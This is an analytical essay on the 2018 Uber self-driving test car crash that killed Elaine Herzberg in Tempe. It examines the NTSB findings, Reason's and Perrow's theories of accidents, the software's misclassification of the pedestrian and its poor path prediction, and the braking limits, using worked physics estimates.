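# The 2018 Uber Test Vehicle Death in Tempe as an Organizational Accident

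## What happened in Tempe, and what would make it an organizational accident?

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Hers is the first recorded death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car. A division of the ride-hailing company Uber operated the car, and the Uber employee who sat in the driving seat to monitor the software was looking down. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the employee's distraction first among the causes, followed by the company's failings.

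The safety operator did not do her job, but she was working in a test program that other people had designed and staffed. Two theories of accidents, by the psychologist James Reason and the sociologist Charles Perrow, explain the connection between a person's failure and the system around it differently. They lead to different answers about whether anyone could have prevented the death.

### The crash

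Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), the division that built and tested the automated car, used five test routes in the Tempe area. One was an 11.2-mile loop through downtown Tempe and along a northbound stretch of North Mill Avenue. ATG's cars had driven this loop about 50,000 times. The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90, a sport utility vehicle, to which ATG had added its own automated driving system (ADS), made up of the software, sensors and computers that steer, accelerate and brake without a human driving. Volvo had fitted the car at the factory with automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when a collision is imminent, but the AEB switched off whenever the ADS was driving.

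The vehicle operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. She was 44 and had worked for ATG since June 2017. ATG's procedures required her to watch the road and the ADS, to keep her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and to take over in an emergency. She had completed this route 73 times with the ADS in control.

On that Sunday evening, the operator was on her second lap. The road was dry and lit by street lamps. At 9:58 p.m., after about 19 minutes under the control of the ADS, the car was traveling up Mill Avenue in the right-hand lane at 45 mph, the posted limit. Herzberg was walking her bicycle across the road from the median, from left to right as seen from the car. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet to the north. Signs on the median prohibited crossing, but a brick pattern across it looked like a path.

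The ADS detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it did not register an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding her would have required harder braking than ATG allowed the ADS to apply, and ATG's design left that situation to the operator. Vasquez had looked down about 6 seconds before the crash. Her phone records show that she was streaming a television show, though she told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet display. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph. The car had been slowing, mainly because its planned route turned right at the next intersection. Herzberg died at the scene, and Vasquez was unhurt.

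### What the NTSB is for, and what it concluded

The NTSB investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends ways to prevent future ones, but it cannot make anyone follow its recommendations. The day after the board adopted its Tempe report, its chairman, Sumwalt (2019), in *Highly Automated Vehicles*, told a Senate committee that the agency sets no operating standards and certifies no companies, people or equipment. Another federal agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), makes the rules for vehicles, while the states traditionally regulate drivers.

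The NTSB also does not assign fault or blame. Under federal regulation, its investigations have no adverse parties and do not determine anyone's rights or liabilities, and a statute bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. "Probable cause" in an NTSB report is therefore a finding about how an accident happened. It is unrelated to the term in American criminal law, which means sufficient grounds for an arrest or a search.

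The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the vehicle operator's failure to watch the road and supervise the ADS because she was visually distracted by her own phone throughout the drive. It listed two tiers of contributing factors. The upper tier covers ATG's failings: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk, ineffective oversight of vehicle operators, and a lack of adequate mechanisms for dealing with automation complacency, which is the poor monitoring that sets in when a person supervises a machine that seldom fails. The board called all three "a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". Safety culture means the shared values, habits and competences that determine how an organization manages safety.

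The board's lower tier contains Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing. The word "impaired" is stronger than the evidence supports. Blood tests found methamphetamine, but elsewhere in the report the board found only that drug use "possibly" dulled her perception and judgment.

This ranking treats Vasquez's distraction as the cause and the company's failings as contributors, but the NTSB also found that ATG's safety culture contributed "specifically to the vehicle operator's extended distraction during the crash trip". If that is right, the company's failings helped cause the distraction. The board also described prolonged visual distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". An employer can expect a typical effect in many of its operators, so it is odd to blame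 the distraction mainly on one of them.

Still, the ranking has a basis. The board concluded that had Vasquez been attentive, she would likely have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least soften the impact. Her distraction therefore passes an ordinary test for a cause, since without it the death probably would not have happened. ATG had also made the operator its primary countermeasure in an emergency, so her inattention removed the protection on which the whole test relied. But other factors might pass the same causal test, and the probable cause statement gives no rule for ranking them. The board seems to have ranked them mostly by how close in time they were to the impact.

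The board's six recommendations address the contributing factors more than the probable cause. Two went to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators and one to ATG. In all six, the board asked organizations to change how they plan, review or supervise tests. This is partly because the NTSB's job is to prevent future accidents, and advice to one operator would prevent very little.

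### Reason: active failures and latent conditions

Reason spent much of his career studying this relation between the person nearest the accident and the people further removed from it. The phrase "organizational accident" comes from his book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), which distinguishes accidents rooted in the daily functioning of an organization from individual accidents, which are more frequent and often end in blame for one person.

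In the *British Medical Journal* article *Human error*, Reason (2000) contrasted two ways of thinking about mistakes. The "person approach" attributes accidents to the forgetfulness, inattention or carelessness of frontline workers, and its remedies are discipline, retraining and more written procedures. The "system approach" starts from the premise that people will err even in the best organizations, and focuses on why the defences did not hold. A defence is any layer meant to stop a hazard from causing harm. It can be a piece of engineering, such as an alarm or an automatic shutdown, a procedure, or a person, such as a pilot or a control-room operator. In Tempe, the vehicle operator was one of the defences.

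Reason pictured these layers as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and let the hazard through.

He traced the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system. These are slips, lapses, mistakes and violations of procedure, and their effect is immediate and usually brief. At Chernobyl, the Soviet nuclear plant that exploded in 1986, the operators broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers created earlier, and they can lie dormant for years before they combine with a trigger. Some provoke errors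 in the workplace, through understaffing, fatigue or time pressure. Others leave lasting gaps in the defences, such as alarms that nobody trusts or unworkable procedures. *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) quotes a long passage from the 1997 book that lists "gaps in supervision" and "clumsy automation" among its examples of latent conditions.

In a Royal Society paper, *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) wrote of "latent failures" and traced them primarily to the errors of high-level decision makers. A decade later he called them "latent conditions" and wrote that the decisions behind them "may be mistaken, but they need not be". Many users of the theory ignore the change. For example, *Latent Error (or Latent Condition)*, a glossary entry from the US health research agency AHRQ, treats the two ideas as one. The difference matters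 for judging a company because, on the later wording, a latent condition is not proof of a blunder. Managers can make a defensible choice about money or staff that still opens a hole in the company's defences.

Reason's 1990 paper cites an industry analysis of 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984. The analysis identified 387 root causes and classed 52 per cent as human performance problems and 33 per cent as design deficiencies. Reason concluded that operators had initiated only about 8 per cent of the total. That figure seems to come from a single subcategory, "failure to follow procedures", which made up 16 per cent of the human performance problems. It therefore depends on how the analysts sorted their cases. For example, they had a separate category for lack of knowledge or training, which Reason counted against the organization but a reader less sympathetic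 to operators might count against them. The data support the claim that front-line error accounts for a small share of the causes in nuclear plants, but they cannot establish the share for a test car.

Reason likened latent failures to pathogens already in a body, but admitted that the comparison would be worth little if investigators could identify the pathogens only after an accident. Every organization has many weaknesses, and any accident can be traced back to a few of them. A serious use of the model therefore has to show that someone could have recognized those weaknesses beforehand.

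### Perrow: complexity, coupling and system accidents

Perrow developed his theory from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania where much of the reactor core melted. He published it in 1984 and later added an afterword. *Normal accidents* (Perrow, 1999) starts from the premise that small failures are constant. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings all go wrong, but it usually doesn't matter because there is a backup. Perrow was interested in the occasions when several failures combine.

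Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect each other in unplanned and hard-to-see ways. Most interactions in any system are linear, meaning they follow the expected sequence or are at least visible. A crane operator who sees the hook fail above a boiler knows what will happen next. Perrow's example of a complex interaction is an accident on the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to open where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. Nobody had designed a connection between the tank and the engine room, and the crew could not have known that a slight jolt had created one.

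Tight coupling is the absence of slack. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot wait, the steps must happen in a fixed order, and the only buffers and substitutes are those the designers built in. A university, unlike a nuclear reactor, is loosely coupled because another teacher can take over a class. Both properties are matters of degree.

Where the two occur together, failures can interact in a way nobody anticipated and spread before anyone can step in. Perrow called the result a system accident, or a "normal" one. He meant that the possibility of such an accident is inherent in the system, not that it happens often ("It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once"). Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* recounts how four failures coincided at Three Mile Island. Operators could easily have handled any of them alone, and three had happened before. Together they produced correct but misleading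 readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

Component failure accidents are far more common than system accidents. In these, one or more failures follow a sequence that the designers had anticipated. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the book, distinguishes the two types only by whether the designers foresaw the interaction. Perrow considered component failure accidents preventable. One of his cases broadly resembles Tempe. In a Wyoming uranium mine, a reversing bulldozer crushed a worker who was walking with a probe over his shoulder. Perrow did not class this as a system accident, because mining work of this kind was neither very tightly coupled nor complexly interactive. A heavy vehicle hitting someone on foot is therefore not enough to make a system accident. If Tempe qualifies, it must be because of how the perception, the software and the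 human monitoring affected one another.

Perrow also wrote that in the "quintessential" system accident there are no production pressures and "no one did anything seriously wrong". He therefore excluded 1980s disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, Chernobyl, and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes in all of them.

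Bhopal, Challenger and Chernobyl are also among the disasters Reason used to distinguish active from latent failures. Extensive evidence of bad management makes an accident a good example of Reason's theory but a poor example of Perrow's.

The theories overlap. Reason cited Perrow in 1990, expected complex and tightly coupled systems to contain more latent failures, and described accidents as unforeseen and often unforeseeable combinations. In 2000 he also used the term "system accidents", but for accidents in well-defended systems generally, not in Perrow's stricter sense. The theories differ on what foresight can achieve. Reason thought that nobody can predict every trigger, but that an organization can find and repair its weaknesses without knowing which trigger will come. In a system accident as Perrow defined it, the danger comes from the combination, which inspecting the parts one at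 a time will not reveal.

### What turns on the choice

If the crash was an organizational accident in Reason's sense, better management could have prevented Herzberg's death. Reason insisted that latent conditions can be found and fixed before anyone gets hurt, so the questions for ATG and for Arizona are what they could have known and why they did not act on it. If it was a system accident, careful management would have reduced the number of small failures, but a few of them could still have combined. For systems with that risk that can kill hundreds of people at once, Perrow proposed redesigning them so that their parts interact less and leave more slack, scaling them back sharply, or abandoning them. One test car cannot kill that many people, so redesign is the part of his advice that applies most easily here.

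Calling something a system accident does not have to excuse anyone, either. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), three safety engineers at MIT, accept that complexity and coupling raise the risk. But they think Perrow was too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, or extra layers of backup. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or decouple its parts. They can even limit the harm without predicting its cause, and the three give the example of a shipbuilder, who can provide lifeboats without listing every way a ship could sink. This correction seems fair, and in practice it narrows the gap between the two theories, though not entirely.

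Reason's and Perrow's accounts still differ on the changes ATG made after the crash. ATG put a second operator back in the car and kept Volvo's emergency braking available while the ADS was driving. The NTSB welcomed both changes, partly because they added redundancy. On Reason's account, these were the right changes, and ATG could have made them before March 2018. On Perrow's account, each new safeguard is also another part that can interact with the rest of the system, and some deaths of this kind would result from the design however well ATG ran its tests.

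## Why did the software fail to predict that she would cross its path?

The ADS detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and kept tracking her until the car hit her, but it wrongly predicted where she was going. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every path it predicted for her lay outside the car's lane.

### From sensors to a motion plan

ATG's car carried three main kinds of sensor. A lidar unit on the roof measured distances by timing pulses of laser light and had a range of just over 100 meters (328 feet) in every direction. Eight radars did the same with radio waves, and their long-range scan reached 180 meters (591 feet) in a narrow beam. Eleven cameras supplied images. The ADS used a detailed map of the route as its initial motion plan and adjusted the car's speed and steering in response to what the sensors detected.

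The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical paper from the same investigation, describes how the ADS handled each object. The ADS first combined data from the three sensor systems, a step called fusion, using a priority scheme that favored some sensors over others and newer observations over older ones. It then estimated the object's speed and heading and put it in one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle, or "other" for unknown objects.

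The ADS used an object's class to assign it a goal, meaning what an object of that kind would normally be doing in that place. A vehicle in a travel lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along the lane. The ADS combined this goal with the object's tracking history, the record of its earlier positions, to generate several possible paths. If one of them crossed the car's path, the ADS changed the motion plan.

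ATG's software predicted an object's path from its class and its past movement, but erased the record of that movement whenever the class changed. That record can, in principle, make up for a wrong class, because someone walking across a lane is still moving sideways even if the software has labeled her a car.

### The timeline

NTSB investigators reconstructed the sequence from data that ATG supplied. Each entry in the table holds until the next one replaces it.

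| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | In the car's path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | No |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static | No |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the left through lane | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other (lidar) | Alternating between static and along the left through lane | No |
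| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static | No |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left through lane | No |
| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Static | Partly |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the car's own lane | Fully |

At 5.6 seconds before impact, Herzberg was about 10 feet from the median curb, where two left-turn lanes were beginning to form. The radar detected her first, probably because she was still slightly beyond the lidar's stated range. It classified her as a vehicle and estimated her speed. By 5.2 seconds, the car had traveled roughly another 26 feet and the lidar had detected her. The ADS treated the lidar's detection as a new object with no tracking history and could not determine its velocity, so the radar's speed estimate apparently did not carry over. It classified the object as "other" and predicted that it would stay where it was.

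At 4.2 seconds before impact, the ADS reclassified Herzberg as a vehicle. The lidar had been detecting her for a second by then, long enough for her to walk 5 or 6 feet, but the ADS dropped those positions and again predicted a static object. It then kept the vehicle label long enough to build a short history and apply a goal. At 3.9 seconds it predicted that this "vehicle" would travel up the left through lane, alongside the car. Herzberg had just stepped into that lane and was walking across it.

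For the next 1.1 seconds, the ADS's classification of her alternated several times between "vehicle" and "other". After each change, the ADS predicted that she would stay still. When the classification stayed the same, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Both predictions were wrong, and neither required the ADS to change its plan, because neither put her in the car's lane.

At 2.6 seconds before impact, the ADS classified Herzberg as a bicycle, the label closest to the truth, and predicted that she was static. A tenth of a second later it predicted that the bicycle would travel up the left lane with the traffic. It kept that prediction for a full second while she walked another 5 or 6 feet across the lane. The loss of her tracking history cannot fully explain this error, because the label did not change during that second and the ADS had recent positions to use. The ADS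 seems to have given more weight to the goal of following the lane than to those positions, though the NTSB cautions that path prediction relied on numerous factors beyond those it listed.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the ADS again classified the object as "other" and detected it partly in the car's lane. It planned to steer around the object to the right. That would have worked for a stationary object, but Herzberg was walking to the right, so the plan steered the car toward the space she was about to enter. At 1.2 seconds, the ADS changed the classification back to bicycle. This time it assigned a goal immediately and placed the bicycle fully in the car's path. It was too late to steer around her, so the ADS registered an emergency and its braking rules took effect.

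After the first detection, every label came from the lidar. The cameras may not have helped much, since Herzberg becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact.

### Three rules that combined

ATG's software discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's class changed. One reason for such a rule is that a change of class can mean the software has confused two objects, so the old positions may belong to the wrong one. Discarding the history also does little harm if changes are rare and the new label holds, because a new history builds up quickly.

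Changes of class are not especially rare. In *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) examined a large set of driving data from the ride-hailing company Lyft. They found that 2.1 percent of road users and other tracked objects changed their most likely class during observation. The wrong labels often lasted, and taking a majority vote over half a second corrected only 1 to 3 percent of the cases. Lyft's software was not Uber's, but the figures suggest that designers of prediction systems should expect unstable labels.

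The ADS also assigned no goal to objects in the class "other" and treated them as static. Unless such an object was directly in the car's path, the ADS did not count it as a possible obstacle. This rule too is defensible on its own. Many unidentified objects beside a road, such as trash cans and construction barriers, are stationary, and a car programmed to predict that all of them would move into its lane would make little progress.

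The ADS did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk. Most people walking beside a road are not about to step into it, and the software could still predict a crossing from a person's observed velocity, as long as it continually detected and classified that person as a pedestrian. But ATG knew that people also cross away from crosswalks, because it trained its operators to watch for them.

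This last rule's contribution is harder to judge because the ADS never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian and so never applied the rule to her. The NTSB attributed the misclassification to her crossing away from a crosswalk, since the design did not consider jaywalkers. This explanation seems to conflate classification with path prediction. A missing crossing goal can explain why software predicts the wrong path for a pedestrian, but not why it labeled her a vehicle. Elsewhere the board listed the wrong classification, the lost history and the missing goal as separate reasons, which is more convincing. The missing goal mattered because even if the ADS had briefly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, it would have had neither a history nor a crossing goal from which to predict her path.

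Each rule depended on a safeguard that another rule removed. Without a crossing goal, the ADS could still predict a person's path from a continuous record of her movement, but it erased that record whenever it changed her classification. Losing the record did little harm if the new class had a sensible goal, but "other" had none, and the goals for vehicles and bicycles were to continue along the road. Treating unknown objects as static was safe if they stayed still, but a person walking in from the side would count as an obstacle only once she had reached the car's path. Together, the rules made one steady walk across the road appear to be a series of new objects, each either stationary or moving up the next lane. This interaction makes the crash a candidate for Perrow's category of system accident.

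The ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and ATG had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier. But the ADS did not count repeated changes in an object's classification as a fault, so the lack of a fault report does not show that perception was working well. As far as the data show, nothing had broken, and the software mostly worked as ATG had designed it to.

### A rough calculation of her path

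The recorded positions contained enough information to predict the crossing. The following estimate is a rough calculation from distances in the NTSB report and assumes that Herzberg walked straight across at a constant speed.

The northbound road was 51 feet wide at the crash site. A 4-foot bicycle lane and two 13.6-foot through lanes took up 31.2 feet on the right, which left 19.8 feet for the turn lanes. Measured from the median curb, the left through lane therefore ran from 19.8 to 33.4 feet, and the car's lane from 33.4 to 47 feet. Herzberg walked from the 10-foot mark to about the middle of the car's lane, covering about 30 feet in 5.6 seconds. She walked briskly, at about 5.4 feet per second, or 3.7 mph.

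This figure uses the place of impact, which no software could have known in advance. A fairer test uses two early positions. At 5.6 seconds before impact she was 10 feet from the median curb, and at 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, at about 19.8 feet. She had covered 9.8 feet in 1.7 seconds:

9.8 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 5.8 feet per second

At that moment the car was about 243 feet from the point of impact and traveling at 44.8 mph, or 65.7 feet per second. If it held its speed, it would arrive in about 3.7 seconds. By then she would be at:

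19.8 + (5.8 × 3.7) ≈ 41 feet

The predicted position is within about a foot of the middle of the car's lane. On the same assumptions, she would have entered the lane about 1.5 seconds before the actual impact, which is when the ADS first recorded an object partly in its path. Even if both measured positions are off by a foot in the directions that shift the prediction most, it ranges from about 36 to 46.5 feet, which is still inside the lane.

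A tracker that kept her history could therefore have predicted the conflict 3.9 seconds before impact. By a similar estimate, the car could then have stopped in about 140 feet, ignoring any delay, without exceeding ATG's limits on the ADS's braking.

A system could not rely on straight-line extrapolation alone, because people stop and turn, and the car would brake for many who were never going to cross. Keeping the history of Herzberg's movement might not have been enough to correct the prediction of ATG's software. During the second when it consistently classified her as a bicycle, it had a short history and still predicted that she would follow the lane. It also needed to give more weight to her movement than to the way bicycles usually behave.

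### What Uber changed

When ATG resumed road tests in December 2018, its software now kept an object's earlier positions when the object's class changed. It predicted paths using both those positions and the goals allowed for the class, and it could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing even away from a crosswalk. The NTSB does not mention a separate change for "other" objects, though the saved positions should at least show that such an object has been moving.

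At the investigators' request, ATG ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software to see what difference the changes would have made. ATG reported that this version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 meters (290 feet), 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It also predicted that she would cross into the car's path, and it would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. According to ATG, this would have prevented the crash.

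The result is plausible, but it is weak evidence about how safe the new software was. The company ran the simulation itself, on a case it already knew, after six months of further development. One success does not show how the software would handle other people crossing in other places, or how often it would brake for people who were not going to cross. The September version also contained other changes, so the simulation cannot show which change made the difference. Because the new software classified Herzberg correctly early on, the run provides little evidence about whether the retained history would have saved her if the software had kept mislabeling her.

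### How newer systems handle an uncertain class

Changes in an object's label are a warning that its classification is uncertain. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), a study of conflicting goals in automated vehicles, uses Tempe as an example of a car without a robust strategy for resolving such uncertainty. It argues that slowing down to gain time would probably have been safe, since there were no other cars on the road, and would quite likely have saved Herzberg's life. ATG's software could not easily do this because it predicted an object's path from one class at a time and did not account for uncertainty about that class when planning the car's motion.

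One remedy is to give the predictor the probability of every class an object might belong to, not just the most likely one. Ivanovic and colleagues built a predictor that uses these probabilities together with the object's motion history. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) connected it to a planner and compared it in simulated driving with a similar predictor that ignores class probabilities. When both predicted eight seconds ahead, the planner with Ivanovic's predictor had an overall driving score of 0.79, against 0.55 for the other, and kept a larger safety margin. However, the simulated scenarios contained no class probabilities, so the advantage cannot have come from using them during the test. It may have come from training on data that included them. Shah and colleagues note that most predictors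 still ignore uncertainty from perception.

A system can also use an object's track to stabilize its label. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes a roadside lidar system whose labels sometimes shift while its estimate of an object's size is still growing. It proposes favoring the class that has been most probable over the object's whole track. ATG's rule instead discarded the track when the object got a new label.

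Other researchers have tried to make prediction depend less on how an object is classified. *Integrating Specialized and Generic Agent Motion Prediction with Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps* (Asghar, Rummelhard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the area around the car into a grid. It estimates whether each cell is free, occupied by something static, occupied by something moving, or unknown, and how fast the cell's contents are moving. The system predicts vehicles separately, because knowing that something is a vehicle helps predict its behavior, but it also forecasts the movement of things it cannot identify. Such a system could have registered Herzberg as something moving to the right, however it classified her.

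*TriO* (Sykora, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a model, developed at the self-driving company Waabi, that learns from raw camera, lidar and radar data without human labels. The model predicts which points in space will be occupied, how their contents will move, and whether they would block the car. The researchers argue that no fixed list of classes can cover every rare object on a road. They tested the model on recorded driving data, which shows how well it predicts but not how safely a car would drive with it.

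Some recent work focuses on recognizing unknown objects. *Open-Set LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation Guided by Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (Mohan, Hindel and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's uncertainty to identify objects outside its training classes. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) proposes a way to separate any object, known or unknown, from the background. These methods address a weakness in ordinary detectors, but ATG's software already had a class for unknown objects. Its main problem in Tempe was predicting how those objects would move.

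Unstable labels also remained a problem after Tempe. In 2023 a car struck a pedestrian, who then entered the path of a robotaxi operated by the company Cruise. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) reports that the robotaxi detected the person only intermittently from then on and never regained steady tracking. It last classified the person correctly 0.3 seconds before hitting them.

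Another option is a separate safety layer that does not classify objects. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design of this kind, Perception Simplex, in which a simple lidar program checks only whether an obstacle exists. Its designers can mathematically guarantee that it detects obstacles that are tall enough for their distance. If the main software misses a dangerous obstacle, the safety layer overrides it. But such a layer would still need some estimate of where an obstacle is going to react in time to a person walking in from the side. It can also make the car overcautious, because its only response is a full stop.

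## Why did no automatic brake stop or slow the car?

The ADS registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and in that time the car slowed by only about 4 mph. Two automatic systems could have slowed it much more. The ADS controlled the brakes throughout the drive, but ATG's rules kept it from braking hard in this situation. Volvo's AEB was off, as was the forward collision warning that came with it.

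### Two restrictions that reporters merged

ATG made two separate decisions about emergency braking, for different reasons. Many accounts of the crash combine them by stating that Uber had disabled emergency braking. The NTSB's four-page *Preliminary Report* of May 2018 described them separately. One paragraph explained that Volvo's functions, including the AEB, did not operate under computer control. A later paragraph on Uber's own software, citing the company, stated that emergency braking maneuvers "are not enabled" under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

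The wording was easy to misread. Bloomberg's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn't Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018), published the same day, said Volvo's automatic brakes were switched off to prevent "erratic behavior." The Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn't Set to Stop*, a summary on a University of Texas website, made the same mistake and added that Volvo's system had recognized the emergency, although that system was off. In Jalopnik's *Why Volvo's Auto-Braking System Might Have Kept The Self-Driving Uber Crash From...*, an article on a car news site, an NTSB spokesman clarified that the system unable to carry out the emergency maneuver was Uber's, which was still in development.

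In 2019 the NTSB published a fuller account, which changed several details.

| | Preliminary account, May 2018 | Final account, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| When the ADS registered the emergency | 1.3 seconds before impact | 1.2 seconds before impact |
| What counted as emergency braking | Deceleration above 6.5 m/s² | Deceleration above 7 m/s², or jerk above 5 m/s³ |
| What the ADS could do | No emergency braking | Brake up to its limits after one second, if that would prevent the collision |
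| Alert to the operator | None | None at first, then a sound if the collision was unavoidable |

In Tempe the ADS alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, the alert came only after the period in which the ADS withheld the brakes. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* contradicts this account by reporting that the alert came during that period.

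### How the ADS handled an emergency

ATG set two limits on the ADS's braking. The ADS could decelerate the car by at most 7 m/s² (0.71 g), and jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, could not exceed 5 m/s³. Starting from no braking, the ADS could therefore reach a deceleration of at most 5 m/s² after one second. If preventing a collision required exceeding either limit, the situation counted as an emergency.

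The ADS then began what ATG called action suppression, withholding its planned braking for one second. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and calculated another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. The ADS played no sound and showed no message to alert her when the second began.

If the hazard was still there after the one-second delay and the operator had not acted, the ADS calculated whether it could prevent the collision within its two limits. If it could, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded the alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

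The ADS still had some ability to brake in an emergency, but it could seldom have used it in practice. A car that does not brake for a second gets closer to the obstacle, so a stop that required too much braking at the start of that second requires even more at the end. The ADS could pass the final test only if the situation had eased, for example because the obstacle had moved away or the original estimate had been wrong. The preliminary report's phrase "not enabled" was therefore nearly accurate for a person who stayed in the car's path.

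ATG told investigators that it had introduced action suppression because of false alarms, in which the ADS detected a hazard that did not exist. Without the delay, the car might have braked or swerved violently when it did not need to. The concern was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for no visible reason can cause a rear-end crash. ATG's records show 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB's summary of these records does not show how many of those 25 followed needless braking.

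The NTSB accepted part of this reasoning, writing that briefly suppressing a planned motion "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" because a developmental system will make errors. It objected to combining that delay with a design that did not brake for mitigation, meaning braking that reduces the speed of a collision without preventing it. In the NTSB's view, the combination reduced the layers of protection and made testing on public roads riskier.

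The risk of a false alarm is a much weaker reason for withholding hard braking than for delaying it. The ADS had just spent a second checking the hazard, and the hazard was still there. A false alarm was still possible but less likely by then, and the rule withheld hard braking when a collision seemed certain.

### What braking could have achieved

A car that brakes at a constant rate loses speed evenly, so its average speed during the stop is half its starting speed, v. With a deceleration of a, it stops in v ÷ a seconds. Multiplying the average speed by the time gives the distance it needs:

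stopping distance = v² ÷ 2a

Because the speed is squared, a car going twice as fast needs four times the distance.

When the ADS registered the emergency, v was 43.2 mph, or 19.3 meters per second. The distance to Herzberg follows from the recorded speeds. The car slowed from 43.2 to 40.5 mph over the next second, during which it covered about 18.7 meters. It covered about 3.5 meters more in the last 0.2 seconds. It therefore had about 22.3 meters (73 feet) left. At ATG's limit of 7 m/s², and ignoring the limit on jerk for the moment, it needed:

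19.3² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 26.6 meters

That is 4 meters more than the car had. Stopping in 22.3 meters would have taken a deceleration of about 8.4 m/s², or 0.85 g. ATG did not allow the ADS to brake that hard, although Tempe police determined that the car could average 0.92 g on that stretch of road. One second later, when action suppression ended, the car was 3.5 meters from Herzberg, and stopping would have taken almost 5 g, which no road car can manage.

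Braking could still have made the impact slower. The same formula, rearranged, gives the speed of a car that has braked over a distance d:

impact speed = √(v² − 2ad)

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 meters per second

That is about 17 mph, assuming the car reached 7 m/s² instantly. The jerk limit did not allow that. At 5 m/s³, the braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to build up fully, longer than the car had. While braking builds up at a steady rate j, a car with initial speed v slows to v − jt²/2 after t seconds and covers a distance of vt − jt³/6. The car would have covered the 22.3 meters in just over 1.2 seconds and hit Herzberg at about 15.5 meters per second, or 35 mph.

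The table gives results for several kinds of braking, each beginning 1.2 seconds before the recorded impact. The calculated figures assume that the brakes respond instantly and the car keeps going straight.

| Braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | About 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ (ATG's limit after the crash) | About 23 mph |
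| 7 m/s² at once | About 17 mph |
| 0.92 g at once | None; the car stops about 5 feet short |

The car was already slowing at roughly 1 m/s² for its turn. If the braking had built up from there, the 35 mph result would fall to about 31 mph. The last row is too optimistic because no brakes reach full force instantly. With a 0.2-second delay, the car would have hit her at about 14 mph.

Removing ATG's action suppression rule alone would have helped little. The ADS would have gone straight to its final test, determined that it could not prevent the collision within its limits, and sounded the alert while slowing gradually. The operator would have heard the alert one second earlier, about the time a very quick driver needs to react. If ATG had also allowed braking for mitigation, the jerk limit would still have kept the impact speed above 30 mph. Reducing the impact speed to about 17 mph would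 have required changing all three rules.

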